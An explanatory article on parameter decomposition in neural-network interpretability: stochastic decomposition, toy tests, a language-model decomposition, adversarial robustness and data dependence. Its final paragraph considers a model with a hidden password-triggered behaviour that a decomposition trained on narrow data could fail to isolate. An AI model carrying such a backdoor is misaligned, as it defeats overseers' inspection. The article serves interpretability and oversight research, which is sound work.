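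In a reply to the post, a researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition described similar problems in their own work. They recommended deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible, instead of deleting all of them at once. In the sum above, restoring only the node that contributes −6 lowers the total from 7 to 1, which exposes the omission. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which researchers could replace an irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary text.

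### A pattern across many weights

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained network. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

```
 3   1       2   2       1  -1
 1   3   =   2   2   +  -1   1
```

Suppose the two inputs are always either equal or opposite. If they are 1 and 1, the outputs are 4 and 4. The first component produces these, and the second outputs zero. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and −2, and they come entirely from the second component.

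Read by itself, the weight of 1 in the top right corner is a weak excitatory connection. In the decomposition, it is the sum of a weight of 2 in one pattern and −1 in another. The network never uses both patterns on the same input, so the weight of 1 doesn't describe either of the two things the layer does.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the attribution-based version. They treat all the network's weights as one long list, and each component is a list of the same length. Training adjusts the components to meet three objectives:

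- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on each input, a small number of components reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as few directions and layers as possible.

For minimality, the method uses the slope of an output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component matters to that output. It keeps the highest-scoring components, runs the network with their sum as its weights, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. For simplicity, it penalises a measure related to a matrix's rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Both components in the example above have rank one.

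### Random deletion instead of slopes

The attribution-based method takes a lot of memory and compute because each component is as large as the whole network. It also requires someone to choose how many components to keep, and it relies on slopes, which can be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems.

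Their version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which makes it possible to separate features in superposition. A small additional network predicts the importance, g, of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random strength:

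> strength = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength, and the output should stay the same regardless. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero, so the method keeps a subcomponent only when weakening it would change the output.

Random strengths rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Suppose each training example had its own component, which produced the right output for that example alone. Keeping only each example's component would reproduce every answer, but the components wouldn't explain how the network works. With random strengths, the components for other examples can also be partly on, which disturbs the output.

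Both groups tested their methods on toy networks whose right decomposition they thought they knew. One was the model that stores more features than it has dimensions. It should decompose into the columns of its weight matrix, one for each feature.

| Toy network | Attribution-based version | Stochastic version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Right directions, about 11% too small | Right directions, within 1% of the right size |
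| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Right directions, about 6% too small | Right directions, within 1% of the right size |
| The same models with an extra layer that copies its input | Failed | Recovered the components |
| 100 functions computed with 50 neurons | 100 components | 100 for the weights into the neurons, one large one for the weights out |
| The same kind of task spread over three layers | Struggled | Recovered the components |

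The network with 50 neurons best shows why the unit might need to be a pattern of weights. It computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, so it uses several neurons for each input and each neuron for several inputs. Both methods found a pattern of incoming weights for each input.

The attribution-based version split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, while the stochastic version found 50 subcomponents that always act together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the stochastic result is right and the attribution-based one came from a poor choice of how many components to keep. But they weren't sure of the correct answer beforehand, so this part of the test can't show that either method recovers a known answer.

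### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides using random strengths, they searched for the strengths that would damage the output most. They also added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, because a single rank-one subcomponent can combine unrelated jobs that the network does on different inputs.

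The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 are important at any one token. It leaves out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and activations to predictions. The subcomponents add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
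| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant subcomponents deleted | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss increases from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12% of its training. The subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore account for much of what the model learned later.

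When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count), so the method did not keep dividing the network into finer pieces. With transcoders, which replace layers with sparsely active features, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, a subcomponent that helps form queries and another that helps form keys make the model attend to recent tokens. Both have substantial weights in several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of this mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

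The researchers also changed which emoticons the model predicts by editing what a single subcomponent writes. In a later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better after the author narrowed it to one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. Successful edits are useful evidence because they test a label by changing the weights, but these are only two cases.

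### Six pieces or 150

To predict "her" after "The princess lost", the model seems to need only six subcomponents at particular positions. It still predicts "her" when the rest are deleted, and the same six also work for "The lady lost". They include a path that carries information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and another through which "lost" makes a pronoun more likely.

When Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary restore any of the deleted subcomponents, at full or partial strength, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 subcomponents rather than six. The six subcomponents explain how the model could arrive at "her", but they leave out whatever keeps other parts of the model from producing a different word. Drori's circuits have the same weakness, and here the researchers could measure how much the smaller set had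 missed.

For "The prince lost", the longer search kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit. The short version again had six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

The full decomposition isn't completely robust either. An adversary could push the model's predictions away from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of searching, and by 40.2 with 320 steps, which left the predictions with almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can combine many small pieces of random interference that would hardly ever matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough.

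In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That seems optimistic, because the largest model the team had decomposed was tiny by current standards. The team also acknowledges in the paper that it hasn't explained how the subcomponents interact inside the activation functions. The paper's graphs for individual sentences use local slopes, which can underestimate the effect of removing a subcomponent.

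### The same weights on different inputs

One objection to judging any network from its weights is that its effects also depend on its inputs. Suppose a controller opens a valve by ReLU(x − 10), where x is a pressure reading. In a factory where the pressure never exceeds 8, the valve stays shut. In another, the pressure reaches 15, so the valve opens by 5 and the room floods. The controller has the same weight and bias in both factories, so nobody could tell from them alone whether it is safe.

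The weights and biases determine what the controller would do at every pressure, so the objection doesn't rule out predictions of the form "if this input occurs, the network will do that". A readable network should make such predictions easier, including for inputs that nobody has tried.

The sparse model's bracket circuit, for example, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a simple list with one open bracket in ten tokens would average 0.1 and get one closing bracket, while a nested list with two in ten would average 0.2 and get two.

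Gao and colleagues realised from studying the circuit that this method would fail in two situations. A comment with two stray open brackets before a simple list could raise the average to 3/12 = 0.25, so the model would wrongly add two closing brackets. A 40-token nested list would lower it to 2/40 = 0.05, so the model would wrongly add only one. Both inputs caused these errors in the sparse model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers still couldn't tell from the weights how often programmers write such lists.

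These predictions succeeded because the new inputs used the mechanism the researchers had already found. In Drori's experiment with two names of the same gender, the circuit was wrong for the new inputs because the search had used only prompts with one name of each gender. Reading every weight in such a circuit correctly wouldn't help, because the mistake was in choosing which weights to read. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a partial remedy, which is to test explanations of individual weights on the whole training distribution instead of one task.

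Parameter decomposition depends on the inputs in a deeper way, because they determine what the components are. In the two-by-two example, the inputs were always equal or opposite. If only one input is ever active at a time, the layer needs both of those components on every example. Splitting the matrix into its columns is now better, because each example needs only one:

```
 3   1       3   0       0   1
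 1   3   =   1   0   +   0   3
```

The best explanation of the weights has changed, although the weights are the same. Braun and colleagues accept this dependence on the data in their definition of minimality, which requires using few components on the network's training distribution.

The sign of an interaction can depend on the data too. Bushnaq and colleagues use the fixed weights to calculate how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact, but they also need the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on real text to tell whether the interaction usually raises or lowers attention.

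The components must add up to the original weights, whatever the input. If a model has a hidden behaviour triggered only by a secret password, the weights behind it must therefore be somewhere in the sum. But if the password never appears in the data used for the decomposition, nothing in the training makes the method give that behaviour its own component. The weights could end up in the remainder or among subcomponents that look unused, and someone who studied only the active subcomponents would miss them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save computation, which would leave more of its possible behaviour outside the data.
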